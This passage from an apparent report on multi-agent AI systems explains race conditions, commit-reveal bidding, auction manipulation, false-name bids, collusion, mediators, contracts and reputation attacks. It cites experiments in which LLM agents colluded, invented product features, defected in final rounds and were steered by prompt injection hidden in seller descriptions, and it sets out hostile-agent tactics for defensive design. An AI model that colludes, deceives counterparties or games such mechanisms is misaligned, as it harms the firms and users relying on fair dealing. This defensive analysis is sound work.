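Another approach is to join the check and the action in a single tool, so that the model doesn't run between them. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) found a possible race in 56 of 66 everyday tasks, such as banking and travel booking. Joining the steps shortened the gap by 95%, to less than a tenth of a second. But even combined with two other defences, it lowered the share of runs containing a race only from 12% to 8%. The automatic detector that decided which steps to join found at most a quarter of the risky sequences.

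There is still little evidence on this attack. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, listed only these two papers on it.

A shared booking system can eliminate the gap between checking a schedule and reserving a slot by doing both in one step. *S-Bus* (2026) describes the race in which two agents read the same version of a record, both prepare changes, and one change silently overwrites the other. To prevent this, each request can name the version it relies on, for instance "reserve the bay if the schedule is still at version 14". If the schedule has changed, the request fails and the agent has to read the schedule again. But a fast agent can keep changing the schedule so that a slow one never succeeds.

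Version numbers also miss some conflicts. In a test by Lyu and colleagues, one agent was replacing faulty software on a group of servers while another was setting up a trial copy of one service. The second agent copied the faulty version just before the first replaced it. Neither agent overwrote the other's work, and both reported success, but the trial copy was faulty. To catch this conflict, the second agent's request would have had to include the version of everything it had read as well as of what it was changing.

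### Copying a visible bid

If the bakery's agent openly offers €50 for a truck, the dairy's agent can wait, read the offer and bid €51. It can likewise copy a good forecast or a loading plan instead of making its own.

Commit-reveal prevents this by splitting the choice into two stages.

1. Each agent combines its bid with a long random number and its own name, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the result. Nobody can work out the bid from the fingerprint.
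2. When all the fingerprints are in, each agent publishes its bid and random number. The others recompute the fingerprint and reject the bid if it doesn't match.

Without the random number, the dairy's agent could compute the fingerprint of every whole-euro bid up to €500 and see which one matched. Without the name, it could copy the bakery's fingerprint and then copy the bid when the bakery's agent revealed it.

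A hostile agent can still refuse to reveal its bid. The brewery's agent might wait to see the other bids and then keep its own sealed if it no longer likes the price. Requiring a deposit that an agent loses if it stays silent discourages this, provided the deposit is worth more than the agent could gain. The procedure also takes an extra round, and agents can't adjust their bids if they learn something new after the first stage.

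### Waiting until the deadline

In open bidding that ends at six, the brewery's agent could wait until one second before the close to outbid the bakery's agent. The bakery's agent needs ten seconds to produce an answer, so it would lose even if the bakery were willing to pay more.

One defence is to end the bidding at a random moment. If bidding is equally likely to close at any time between 5:50 and 6:00, an agent that waits until 5:59 has a 90% chance of being too late. The close may also come before honest agents have made their best offers, and somebody has to choose the moment without revealing or influencing it. The agents can choose it together by adding up numbers from a commit-reveal round, but the last agent to reveal can again withhold its number if it doesn't like the result.

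The other defence is to extend the deadline, for example by five minutes after every late bid. This gives slow agents time to answer, but a hostile agent can keep the bidding open with a series of tiny increases. A minimum increase makes that expensive. A limit on the number of extensions stops it, but the end of the last extension is then a fixed deadline again.

Neither defence works when an outsider sets the deadline. If the depot closes its bookings at six and requires all seven agents to agree, the brewery's agent can hold out until 5:55 and then demand its favourite day. An agreed default weakens this threat. If the group automatically books Tuesday when it hasn't decided by the deadline, the brewery's agent gains nothing by stalling unless it wants Tuesday.

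### Agents that keep undoing each other's work

Agents can also block one another even while all of them keep working. Lyu and colleagues describe two agents that must each set their number to half of the other's. If each agent corrects its number whenever the other's changes, they never finish.

Their remedy is to rank the agents before they start. When an agent changes something that a lower-priority agent has read, the system notifies the lower-priority agent, which decides whether its work needs repair. Notices never go the other way, so the corrections eventually stop. On the ten workloads, this was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other, but about 5% of runs went wrong because an agent misjudged a notice.

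The method relies on agents following the rules. Irreversible actions, such as payments, have to wait until every higher-priority agent has finished. A hostile agent near the top could block payments by all lower-priority agents by never finishing, so the group would also need a time limit.

*Taming the Agentic RAN* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) reports a radio-network experiment from September 2026 in which delay caused two agents to conflict. The agents controlled the capacity of a simulated mobile-phone cell. One gave more capacity to a service that needed fast responses, and the other saved energy by lowering the cap on total capacity whenever some of it was unused. The agents acted every five seconds, but a change took about seven seconds to show up in their data. An agent could therefore keep adjusting capacity after it had already done enough, and the other would then counteract it.

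The researchers added an arbiter, a small program that had to approve every change. It rejected changes that broke the capacity limits, were too small to matter, or came less than eight seconds after the last change to the same setting. The wait was meant to ensure that agents had seen the effect of one change before making the next. If proposals conflicted, the arbiter put service quality ahead of saving energy.

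| | No agents | Service agent alone | Both agents | Both, with the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing in the shared cap, in capacity blocks | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Time the other service had too little capacity | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |
| Time the protected service was too slow | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |

The arbiter almost eliminated the swings and protected the other service, but the service that needed fast responses did no better and may have done worse. The other service's capacity shortage was greatest when the service agent ran by itself, so the conflict wasn't the only cause.

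The experiment is also weak evidence for the waiting period. Of 548 rejected changes, 537 broke the capacity limits and only 11 came too soon. Each setting had five runs, and both agents followed simple fixed rules instead of using a language model.

A hostile agent could use the waiting period to keep other agents from adjusting a setting, by making a small permitted change to it every eight seconds. It could also falsely label its requests as urgent. Natanzi and Tang suggest comparing what agents say a change will do with what it actually does, and isolating agents whose claims don't match the results.

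### Work that needs no fixed order

Timing attacks are much less effective when the order of events doesn't matter. Hellerstein and Alvaro's CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") identifies the tasks for which this is possible. As *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) states it, a task can run without coordination if and only if new information never forces anyone to withdraw an earlier conclusion.

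"At least five trucks have left" is such a conclusion. Once an agent has received five departure reports, no later report can make it false, so agents can read the reports in any order and still agree. But an agent can't be sure that "no truck has broken down" until it knows it has heard from everyone, because a breakdown report may still be on its way. Knowing that everyone has reported requires coordination.

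The same paper applies the theorem to teamwork. People or agents who contribute separately to a shared result don't need to coordinate to keep it consistent. If one person's work builds on another's, each step only has to come after the steps it depends on. Back-and-forth work needs coordination if feedback can overturn earlier results, but not if everyone only adds to them.

*Complete CALM* (2026) extends the theorem to tasks with more than one acceptable outcome. Neither version explains how to redesign a task so that it needs no coordination. *Keeping CALM* (2019), an account by Hellerstein and Alvaro, acknowledges this limit. Coordination can save time or money, so it may be worthwhile even where the theorem doesn't require it.

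An add-only log, like the one for arrival times, is the easiest way to use the theorem. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* describes a travel-planning experiment in which such a log reduced errors from invented details by 18%. The gain came from writing facts down, so the experiment shows that these logs are useful but doesn't test the theorem.

An attacker gains nothing by writing to the log first or last and has no lock to hold, but it can still add false entries or withhold true ones. Correcting false entries makes coordination necessary again, even if nobody deletes anything, because an agent must be sure it has seen every correction to know which entries still stand.

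Scarce resources can't be shared this way. The seven agents can log departures and loading times without waiting for one another, but they still need a lock on the bay because only one truck can use it at a time.

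## How can bidders game the sharing of tasks and resources?

A lock stops two trucks from using the bay at once, but it doesn't determine which firm should get the bay or who should do the loading. First come, first served favours the fastest agent, and in a vote every agent can vote for itself. Bidding can give a truck to the firm that needs it most and a job to the agent that can do it most cheaply, as long as the agents bid honestly.

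### Announcing a job and taking bids

The classic procedure for handing out jobs comes from *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980). Smith designed it for networks of computers that solve a problem together and demonstrated it on a simulated network that used scattered sensors to track vehicles. The agent with a job to give away is the manager, and the agent that does the job is the contractor. Any agent can play either role.

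1. **Announcement.** The manager describes the job, who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. For example, the dairy's agent might need 40 crates of milk loaded at 5:00 on Tuesday by someone with a refrigerated truck.
2. **Bid.** Agents that qualify rank the jobs on offer, and an idle agent bids for the one that suits it best.
3. **Award.** The manager ranks bids as they arrive. It can give the job to the first satisfactory bidder without waiting for the deadline.
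4. **Report.** The contractor sends its results, sometimes with interim reports along the way. If it fails, the manager can announce the job again.

A contractor can also split up its job and hand out the parts in the same way.

Smith's protocol doesn't check whether bids are true, because its agents were all working on the same problem. Forty-five years later, *Agent Exchange* (2025) proposed an auction platform for AI agents with the same gap, and tested the design in a simulation that assumed every agent was honest about its abilities.

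### Claiming too much

Suppose two agents bid to load the milk. The cannery's agent succeeds at such jobs 90% of the time and asks for €100. The brewery's agent succeeds 50% of the time, but it claims 95% and asks for €80. The dairy's agent believes the claim and picks the brewery. An attempt would cost either bidder €30. The table shows what each would earn on average if it got the job.

| When the dairy pays | Brewery | Cannery |
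|---|---|---|
| On award | €50 | €70 |
| Only on proof of completion | €10 | €60 |
| Only on proof of completion, and the contractor loses a €50 deposit if it fails | −€15 | €55 |

Paying only for finished work isn't enough, because an attempt costs little and the brewery's agent still profits. The deposit makes the lie unprofitable and costs the better contractor little. Both rules need proof that the dairy can't simply deny, such as a receipt signed by the depot.

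These rules also let an agent's price reflect its ability. The lowest price at which a contractor breaks even is

price = (cost + deposit × chance of failure) ÷ chance of success

This comes to €110 for the brewery's agent and about €39 for the cannery's. If both agents bid near these prices, the dairy's agent can choose the lower bid without asking how capable each agent is.

However, agents have to know their own chances of success. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models how likely they were to complete each of 93 programming tasks. Each model completed between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but their average forecasts ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview predicted 92.9% and GPT-5.2 predicted 63.2%, although both completed 80.6%.

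The researchers used the same formula to turn these forecasts into bids, with a $2 penalty for failure and a random maximum price of up to $1. Gemini won 84.6% of its simulated auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. A bid based on Gemini's true average would have won at most about half of them. Gemini also had the highest published profit, at 30 cents a task, but that figure seems to exclude the penalties, which would have cost it about 33 cents a task at its failure rate. This was not deliberate cheating, but a dishonest agent could win work in the same way.

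A manager can rely on an agent's record instead of its claims. *Agora* (2026), an auction that divides reasoning tasks among models, adjusts bids for verified competence. It matched or beat other ways of choosing among the same models, but the adjustment needs a lot of data and is less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. Agents can also build up a good record on easy jobs, just as they can build up credibility scores.

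In a live test on 50 tasks, Fradkin and Krishnan showed each model its own record before it bid. The market completed 28 tasks with the records and 23 without them, but an earlier run without them had completed 29, so the improvement may be noise. A single orchestrator model that assigned the work without bidding completed 27, so bidding had no clear advantage with these models.

### Winning a job to stop it from being done

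Deposits work less well against an agent that gains when the job isn't done. Suppose the depot has a display stand worth €300 in sales, and the brewery gets it if the milk doesn't arrive. The brewery's agent bids €1, wins the loading job and does nothing. The brewery loses its €50 deposit but is still €250 better off.

To prevent this, the deposit would have to exceed €300, but the dairy's agent may not know about the display stand. A very large deposit would also keep out small, honest firms. The dairy's agent could instead make a backup award, naming the cannery as reserve and giving it the job if the brewery's truck hasn't arrived by 4:30. The milk still gets loaded, so the brewery gains nothing by stalling. However, the cannery has to keep a truck free and will want a fee for that.

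Fradkin and Krishnan used a simple version of this in their live test. If a model failed, it couldn't retry the task, and the next-best eligible bidder took over. Their system also penalized a failed bidder more if it had reported higher confidence.

A reserve also helps against an agent that bids low and then raises its price. If the brewery's agent demands another €60 at 4:50, the dairy's agent can refuse only if someone else is ready.

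Low bids can do harm even when no agent plans to fail. In one market simulated in *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five firms run by language models sold the same product for a year. Buyers compared three firms and chose the cheapest. With Gemini 3 Flash, the firms undercut one another until 87% went bankrupt, and the survivor then raised its price to 3.4 times its cost. With GPT 5.4, 67% went bankrupt, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 none did.

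Telling all five Gemini firms to keep their prices above cost reduced bankruptcies to 7%. But when buyers could compare all five firms, more than 65% still went bankrupt with every model. These results, each from only three runs, suggest that a group that always takes the lowest bid should check whether the bidder can afford to do the work.

### Paying the second-highest bid

When several firms want the same truck, the highest bidder should get it. If the winner pays its own bid, though, every bidder has a reason to bid less than the truck is worth to it. A second-price auction removes this reason by charging the winner the second-highest bid.

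Suppose the truck is worth €90 to the bakery, €65 to the dairy and €40 to the brewery. If all three bid honestly, the bakery wins and pays €65. The bakery's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If it bid €60, it would lose a truck it could have had for €65. If another firm bid €95, the bakery could win by bidding €100, but it would pay €95 for a truck worth €90 to it. Whatever the others bid, the bakery therefore can't do better than bidding €90.

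*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes testing language models on an auction with these same three values but reports no results. Some related evidence comes from markets that match participants with one another. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that language-model agents came closer to the designer's intended outcome when the rules made honesty the best choice. It also warns that models differ in how well they understand the rules.

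### Selling several things at once

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price rule to several items. Agents can bid for any combination of items, and the auction chooses the set of winning bids with the highest total value. Each winner pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

payment = the most the others could have got without this bidder − what the others get with it

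Suppose the depot auctions two half-hour slots at its bay. The bakery bids €7 to park its van in the first slot, the cannery bids €7 to park its van in the second, and the brewery bids €12 for the two slots its large truck needs. The vans win because their bids total €14. Without the bakery, the brewery would have won, and the other bidders would have got €12 of value. With the bakery bidding, they get only the cannery's €7. The bakery therefore pays the €5 difference, and the cannery pays €5 for the same reason.

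Honest bidding is each agent's best choice if every bidder uses one name. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) showed in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* that this no longer holds when a bidder can use several names.

### One bidder with two names

Suppose the dairy and the brewery both have large trucks. The two slots together are worth €10 to the dairy and €8 to the brewery. With honest bids, the dairy wins and pays €8.

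The brewery's agent instead registers as two van operators, one bidding €10 for the first slot and the other bidding €10 for the second. Their combined €20 beats the dairy's bid. Without the first false name, the other bidders could have got at most €10. They still get €10 with it, because the second name wins its slot, so the brewery pays nothing for the first slot. By the same calculation, it pays nothing for the second. The dairy loses the slots, which it valued more than the brewery did, and the depot loses €8.

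The auction can't simply reject such bids, because two real van operators could make the same ones. The attack carries some risk. If a real van operator bid €9 for the first slot, the brewery would have to pay €9, more than both slots are worth to it.

No change to the payment rule can fix this without giving something up. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for combinations of items can both always choose the most valuable allocation and make honest bidding under one name everyone's best choice. The following example shows their argument, using a rival that will pay €11 for both slots.

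1. Two van operators value one slot each at €10, so they should win. Either could have bid just over €1 and still won. The auction therefore can't charge either of them more than about €1, or it would have a reason to bid less.
2. A single firm values each slot at €10 and should also win. It could pose as the two van operators and pay about €2 in total. To remove the temptation, the auction can't charge it more than that when it uses its own name.
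3. Another firm values each slot at only €4, so the rival should win. But this firm could claim to value each at €10 and get both for about €2. It gains by lying, so the auction fails.

The VCG auction is safe from false names under some conditions, for example when the items are identical and each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the last. The danger comes from items that are worth more together, like the two slots for a large truck. The depot could refuse bids for packages, but the dairy might then pay for one slot that it can't use.

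The depot could also sell the whole hour as one item. A bidder would then gain nothing from using a second name, because it could only raise the price. But if the bakery, cannery and brewery bid as before, the brewery wins the hour and gets €12 of value from it, while the two vans would have got €14 together. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents a compromise called the LDS protocol. It withstands false names and produced more value in simulations than always selling everything together, but it doesn't guarantee the most valuable allocation.

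A more general defence is to make extra identities expensive, for example by requiring deposits or credentials. This matters in existing agent markets, where manipulating a typical reputation can cost less than a third of a cent, according to *Anduin* (2026).

Karten and colleagues tested false names in a simulated used-car market with 12 sellers. One dishonest agent controlled several of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. It received less than 5% of the revenue when it controlled three sellers and 10% to 17% when it controlled nine. Buyers avoided most of the bad cars, but they also bid less often, about six times per round instead of ten. Telling buyers to check prices and reputations reduced the dishonest agent's share by about 30% when it controlled six sellers.

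### Bidders that work together

Bidders who can make a deal with one another don't need false names. The dairy's agent could agree to stay out of the auction for the truck. The bakery then pays €40 instead of €65 and can give the dairy part of the €25 it saves.

The second-price rule makes this deal easy to keep. The bakery still bids €90, so the dairy gains nothing by breaking its promise and bidding €65. If winners paid their own bids, the bakery would have to lower its bid to just above €40 to benefit from the deal, and the dairy could then outbid it. A rule that encourages honesty from agents acting alone can therefore make collusion more stable.

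Real bidders can also collude to get the same result as a false-name attack. Suppose two van operators value one slot each at €4, and the dairy values the pair at €10. If the operators each bid €10, they get the slots for free. Identity checks won't prevent this, because both firms exist. Yokoo and colleagues treat false-name bidding as a limited kind of collusion and note that an auction can resist one without resisting the other.

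Language models sometimes collude in experiments. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied markets in which both buyers and sellers made offers. Sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and GPT-4.1 did so more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oversight reduced collusion, but pressure to act urgently could sustain it. Groups that colluded more tended to make less profit, so these models were not very good at colluding.

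Blocking messages between bidders is an easy precaution, although it can't stop firms from making a deal elsewhere. A minimum price also limits what they can gain from such a deal. If the truck's owner won't accept less than €60, the bakery and the dairy save only €5 between them. But the truck stays idle if nobody values it at €60 or more.

### Getting in first

Managers in the contract net can accept the first satisfactory bid, and language models seem to do much the same without being told to. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for one of their offers.

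The customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, although where the effect was weakest, the first offer was only 4.5 times as likely to win as the third. The researchers tested the effect of search-result order with three identical businesses. If they also used identical businesses to test the order of offers, taking the first offer did the customer no harm. The result would then show that agents choose the fastest of several equal offers, but not how much worse a fast offer could be and still win.

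Newer experiments suggest that the effect of order depends on the model and on how much the options differ. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real hotels, then repeat each choice with the order reversed. Five models, all small, picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 responded at least partly to the hotels themselves, though some still favoured one position. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), where models chose between software tools, order mattered most when the descriptions gave them no other basis for choosing. The OpenAI and DeepSeek models usually chose the first of two neutral descriptions, but Claude chose it only 21% of the time.

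The first offer can also influence later ones. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that agents on both sides of a market set their opening prices close to the first price they saw.

A manager can avoid much of this by collecting sealed bids until a deadline and having a program compare them. If a language model has to judge the bids, the manager can run it twice, reversing the order of the bids the second time, and flag any choice that changes. The second run requires an extra model call, and the manager has to wait for the slowest bidder.

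Keeping the list of search results short also helps. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of results from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A bidder with many names could therefore harm customers just by filling the list.

### Making false claims to win customers

Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards, fake reviews and warnings that competitors' food was unsafe. Other descriptions contained hidden instructions to the customer's agent (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also worked well on the small models.

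Telling sellers to be honest may not keep them honest. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model sellers told not to make things up still invented product features under competitive pressure, at rates of 63% to 80% depending on the model.

A customer's agent can check some claims, such as an award, with whoever issued it. It can't easily check whether milk is organic, so the researchers designed a penalty based on complaints:

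loss of reputation = strength × (1 + 3.6 × current reputation) × complaint rate above 7.5%

The threshold protects honest sellers, who receive some complaints by mistake. The penalty is larger for sellers with a good reputation because buyers check their claims less carefully. Sellers get fewer customers as their reputation falls.

In simulations, this protected buyers better than the other penalties tested. Sellers also made up fewer product features, but this depended on a second program that prompted them to reconsider their behaviour whenever their reputation dropped. A dishonest firm has no reason to install that program, although it would still lose customers. Competitors could also file false complaints, so the market should accept complaints only from agents that have bought something. That makes the attack more expensive, but a competitor could still buy one cheap item and complain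 about it.

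## Do contracts, mediators and reputation keep selfish agents to a joint plan?

An auction can decide which firm gets a truck, but the winner may still waste the hours it doesn't need. In the earlier lending example, the bakery and the dairy get 2 each if both lend their spare hours and 1 each if neither does. If only one lends, the lender gets 0 and the other gets 3, so both keep their hours.

Four arrangements can make lending the better choice: dealing with the same partner repeatedly, publishing records of past behaviour, delegating to a mediator, and signing a contract.

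### Dealing with the same partner again

Suppose that after each week there is an 80% chance that the two firms will deal again, so they can expect to deal for five weeks in total. The bakery's agent lends until the dairy's agent refuses once, then keeps its own hours for good. If the dairy's agent always lends, it can expect 5 × 2 = 10. If it refuses in the first week, it can expect 3 that week and 1 in each of the four remaining weeks, or 7 in total. Always lending is better for the dairy's agent as long as the chance of another week is above 50%.

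Under this threat, one broken truck could end the cooperation permanently, because the bakery's agent can't always tell a breakdown from a refusal. A milder strategy, tit-for-tat, copies the other agent's last move. But if both agents use it, one breakdown starts a long series of alternating refusals. An agent can prevent this by sometimes forgiving a refusal, but a selfish partner may then refuse as often as it expects to be forgiven.

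### Records that other agents can read

If the bakery has a different partner each week, the partner it cheats may never get a chance to respond. Public records let the next partner respond instead. Under one rule, an agent loses its good standing if it refuses to lend to a partner in good standing, and nobody lends to an agent that has lost it. If the records are accurate and everyone follows the rule, the dairy's agent can again expect 10 from lending and 7 from cheating.

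The records have to show how the refused agent behaved earlier, as well as who refused. Suppose the dairy's agent has cheated, so the bakery's agent refuses to lend to it. The bakery's agent has followed the rule, but a record of its actions alone makes it look like another cheat. The cannery's agent can tell that the refusal followed the rule only if it also knows what the dairy's agent did earlier.

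### Handing the choice to a mediator

In *Strong mediated equilibrium*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) studied mediators that act for any agent that asks them to. In an earlier version (2006), they described the mediator as reliable but unable to force anyone to use it, so agents can still act for themselves.

For the bakery and the dairy, the plan could be as follows:

- If both agents delegate, the mediator lends both firms' hours.
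- If only one agent delegates, the mediator keeps that firm's hours.

Each agent now has three options. As before, the bakery's payoff comes first.

| | Dairy lends | Dairy keeps | Dairy delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bakery lends** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Bakery keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Bakery delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating never leaves the bakery's agent worse off than keeping its hours. If the dairy's agent acts for itself, the bakery's agent gets the same either way. If the dairy's agent delegates, the bakery's agent gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping its hours. The same reasoning applies to the dairy's agent.

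The plan works only because it protects an agent that delegates alone. Suppose the mediator instead lent the hours of anyone who delegated. If the bakery's agent delegated, the dairy's agent could keep its own hours and get 3 instead of 2, so keeping would again be the best choice. Tewolde and colleagues tested mediators on language models in *CoopEval*, and one of their published prompts presents a mediator with this flaw as the winner of the players' vote.

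With more agents, the plan must account for the possibility that several might leave the mediator together. Monderer and Tennenholtz looked for plans under which no group of agents can gain by leaving. Seven agents can form 127 possible groups, and *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this number grows exponentially as agents are added.

### Attaching payments to actions

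A contract changes the payoffs directly. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) gives an example in which an agent that defects pays the other 1.5, and the payments cancel out if both defect. Applied to the trucks, this gives the following payoffs:

| | Dairy lends | Dairy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery lends** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Bakery keeps** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

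The bakery's agent now gets 0.5 more by lending, whatever the dairy's agent does. Any fine above 1 would work, because an agent saves 1 by keeping its hours. When both lend, neither agent pays a fine.

Both agents have to agree to the contract before it takes effect. Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier result that agents don't cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if each can only commit itself to payments, without the other's consent.

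### Testing the four arrangements on language models

*CoopEval* compared these arrangements using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. The models played four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the truck example.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each set a price, and the one with the lower price gained at the other's expense.
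- In a trust game, one player chose whether to invest more money with another, who chose whether to share the returns.
- In a public goods game, three players chose whether to pay into a pool that grew by half and was then split equally.

Every combination of models played each game three times under each arrangement, except reputation, where partners changed every round. Under mediation and contracts, each player proposed a plan or a set of payments, and the players then voted on the proposals. Under repeated play and under reputation, the models saw the last three rounds and were told there was an 80% chance of another round.

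The table gives average scores across all four games. A score of 0 corresponds to the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 to the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After better-scoring models replaced worse ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing a partner's past games | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, also showing the past games of earlier partners | 0.23 | not measured |
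| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no arrangement in place, only the older GPT-4o cooperated often, in about half of its choices in three of the games.

In theory, all the arrangements except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation equally well, so the large differences in results must come from how the models used them. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when the mediator's plan made delegating worthwhile. They handled contracts better, which probably explains most of contracts' lead over mediation.

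The number of players may also matter. In the public goods game, the only one with three players, the published payoffs correspond to scores of 0.33 for repeated play, 0.47 for mediation and 0.88 for contracts. These mechanisms may therefore work less well in a group of seven, although this game also differs from the others in its payoffs.

Reputation did worst, and showing more history made it slightly less effective. Models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Only first-round partners had no history, so this difference may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation over time. Models also cooperated more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what a selfish agent should do. They don't seem to have used the records the way the theory requires.

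### Why the scores rose

The right-hand column of the table comes from a calculation of what would happen if users gradually switched to models that earned more points. Each model starts with an equal share of the population. Over 1,000 steps, models that score well against the current population gain share from the others.

Under mediation, GPT-4o scores 0.24, while Claude and both versions of Gemini score about 0.86. GPT-4o's share therefore shrinks, and the remaining models score higher because they more often meet partners that delegate. Eventually nearly all of them cooperate. Without any arrangement, GPT-4o also scores worst, but because the others exploit its cooperation. Most of the cooperation is lost as GPT-4o disappears.

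The researchers didn't run this calculation for reputation, because partners changed every round and there were no fixed match-ups to score.

This is good evidence that repeated play, mediation and contracts reward cooperation among these six models. But the calculation can't introduce new models or strategies, and Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to later work. A model trained to find weaknesses in contracts could do better than any of the six.

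The study also assumed that everyone paid what they owed and that mediators followed their published plans. In practice, someone also has to decide whether a contract was broken.

### When nobody wants to go first

All four arrangements still allow an outcome in which everyone defects. If the dairy's agent keeps its hours, the bakery's agent gets 1 whether it keeps its own hours or delegates, so it has no reason to delegate. If the dairy's agent refuses to sign the contract, the bakery's signature has no effect.

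An outsider can solve this problem for the mediator by promising a small payment. Suppose the depot offers 0.1 to any agent that delegates alone. Each agent then does better by delegating, whatever the other does, so both delegate and the depot pays nothing. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes the general theorem behind this idea, by Monderer and Tennenholtz. If a game has a stable outcome in which each player makes a definite choice, a third party can promise payments that make each player's part in that outcome their best choice, whatever the others do. It owes nothing if everyone plays their part. However, the agents must believe that the depot would pay.

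### Contracts that favour one side

Agents may agree to cooperate and still share the gains unequally. Suppose the dairy's agent signs the lending contract only if the bakery pays it a fee of 0.9. If both then lend, the bakery gets 1.1 and the dairy gets 2.9. The bakery is still better off if its agent signs, because it would get only 1 without the contract.

In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets when everyone cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's results varied widely between the three runs, so the exact gap is unreliable.

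One defence is for an agent to compare every offer with an equal split, as well as with having no contract. The bakery's agent could reject any contract that gives it less than 40% of the joint gain. But if the dairy's agent won't agree to give it that much, both firms lose the entire gain.

### Cheating in the last round

Repeated play sustains cooperation because an agent that cheats today loses cooperation later. If both agents know that week ten is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating then. Both can foresee this, so lending in week nine won't bring cooperation in week ten, and they may as well cheat in week nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, so in theory they never cooperate.

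Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games of this kind and told them there would be ten rounds. None of the three patterns he highlights matches the full chain of reasoning exactly:

- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth.
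- Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and still did so 57% of the time in the tenth.
- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games. Gemini's pattern is the most dangerous for a partner that judges agents by their record, because its good behaviour over nine rounds didn't predict what it did in the tenth.

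Other experiments also found last-round cheating, though not in every model. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that cooperation in groups of three agents collapsed in the final rounds. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent running on Mixtral noted that its partner had cooperated in both earlier rounds, then defected because there were no future rounds to consider. But the models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), which had up to 32 billion parameters, showed no final drop in cooperation.

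The usual remedy is to keep agents uncertain about when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) ran 15 rounds without telling the models how many there would be, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the end. The study had no comparison group that knew the number of rounds, so it can't show how much the uncertainty helped.

Hiding the end is harder when a lease has a fixed date or when one firm secretly plans to close. A deposit works better in those cases. In the lending example, an agent gains 1 by cheating in the last week, so holding a deposit of more than 1 until after that week removes the temptation.

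### Changing names and buying reviews

A bad record deters cheating only if the cheater has to keep it. If the dairy's agent could appear under a new name every week, it could take 3 each time instead of 2, and it would come out ahead whenever a new name cost less than 1. Treating newcomers with suspicion helps, but it harms honest newcomers in the same way credibility scoring does.

A large public registry shows how weak reputation records can be. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents and their reviews on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined it on three networks from its launch in January 2026 until mid-May, when it had more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 reviews. Each agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, so a dishonest firm could buy an agent with a good record.

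The registry lets reviewers enter almost any number, and its built-in summary takes a plain average. The rating that an attacker needs in order to move an average to a chosen target is

false rating = (number of ratings + 1) × target − number of ratings × current average

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to 0.

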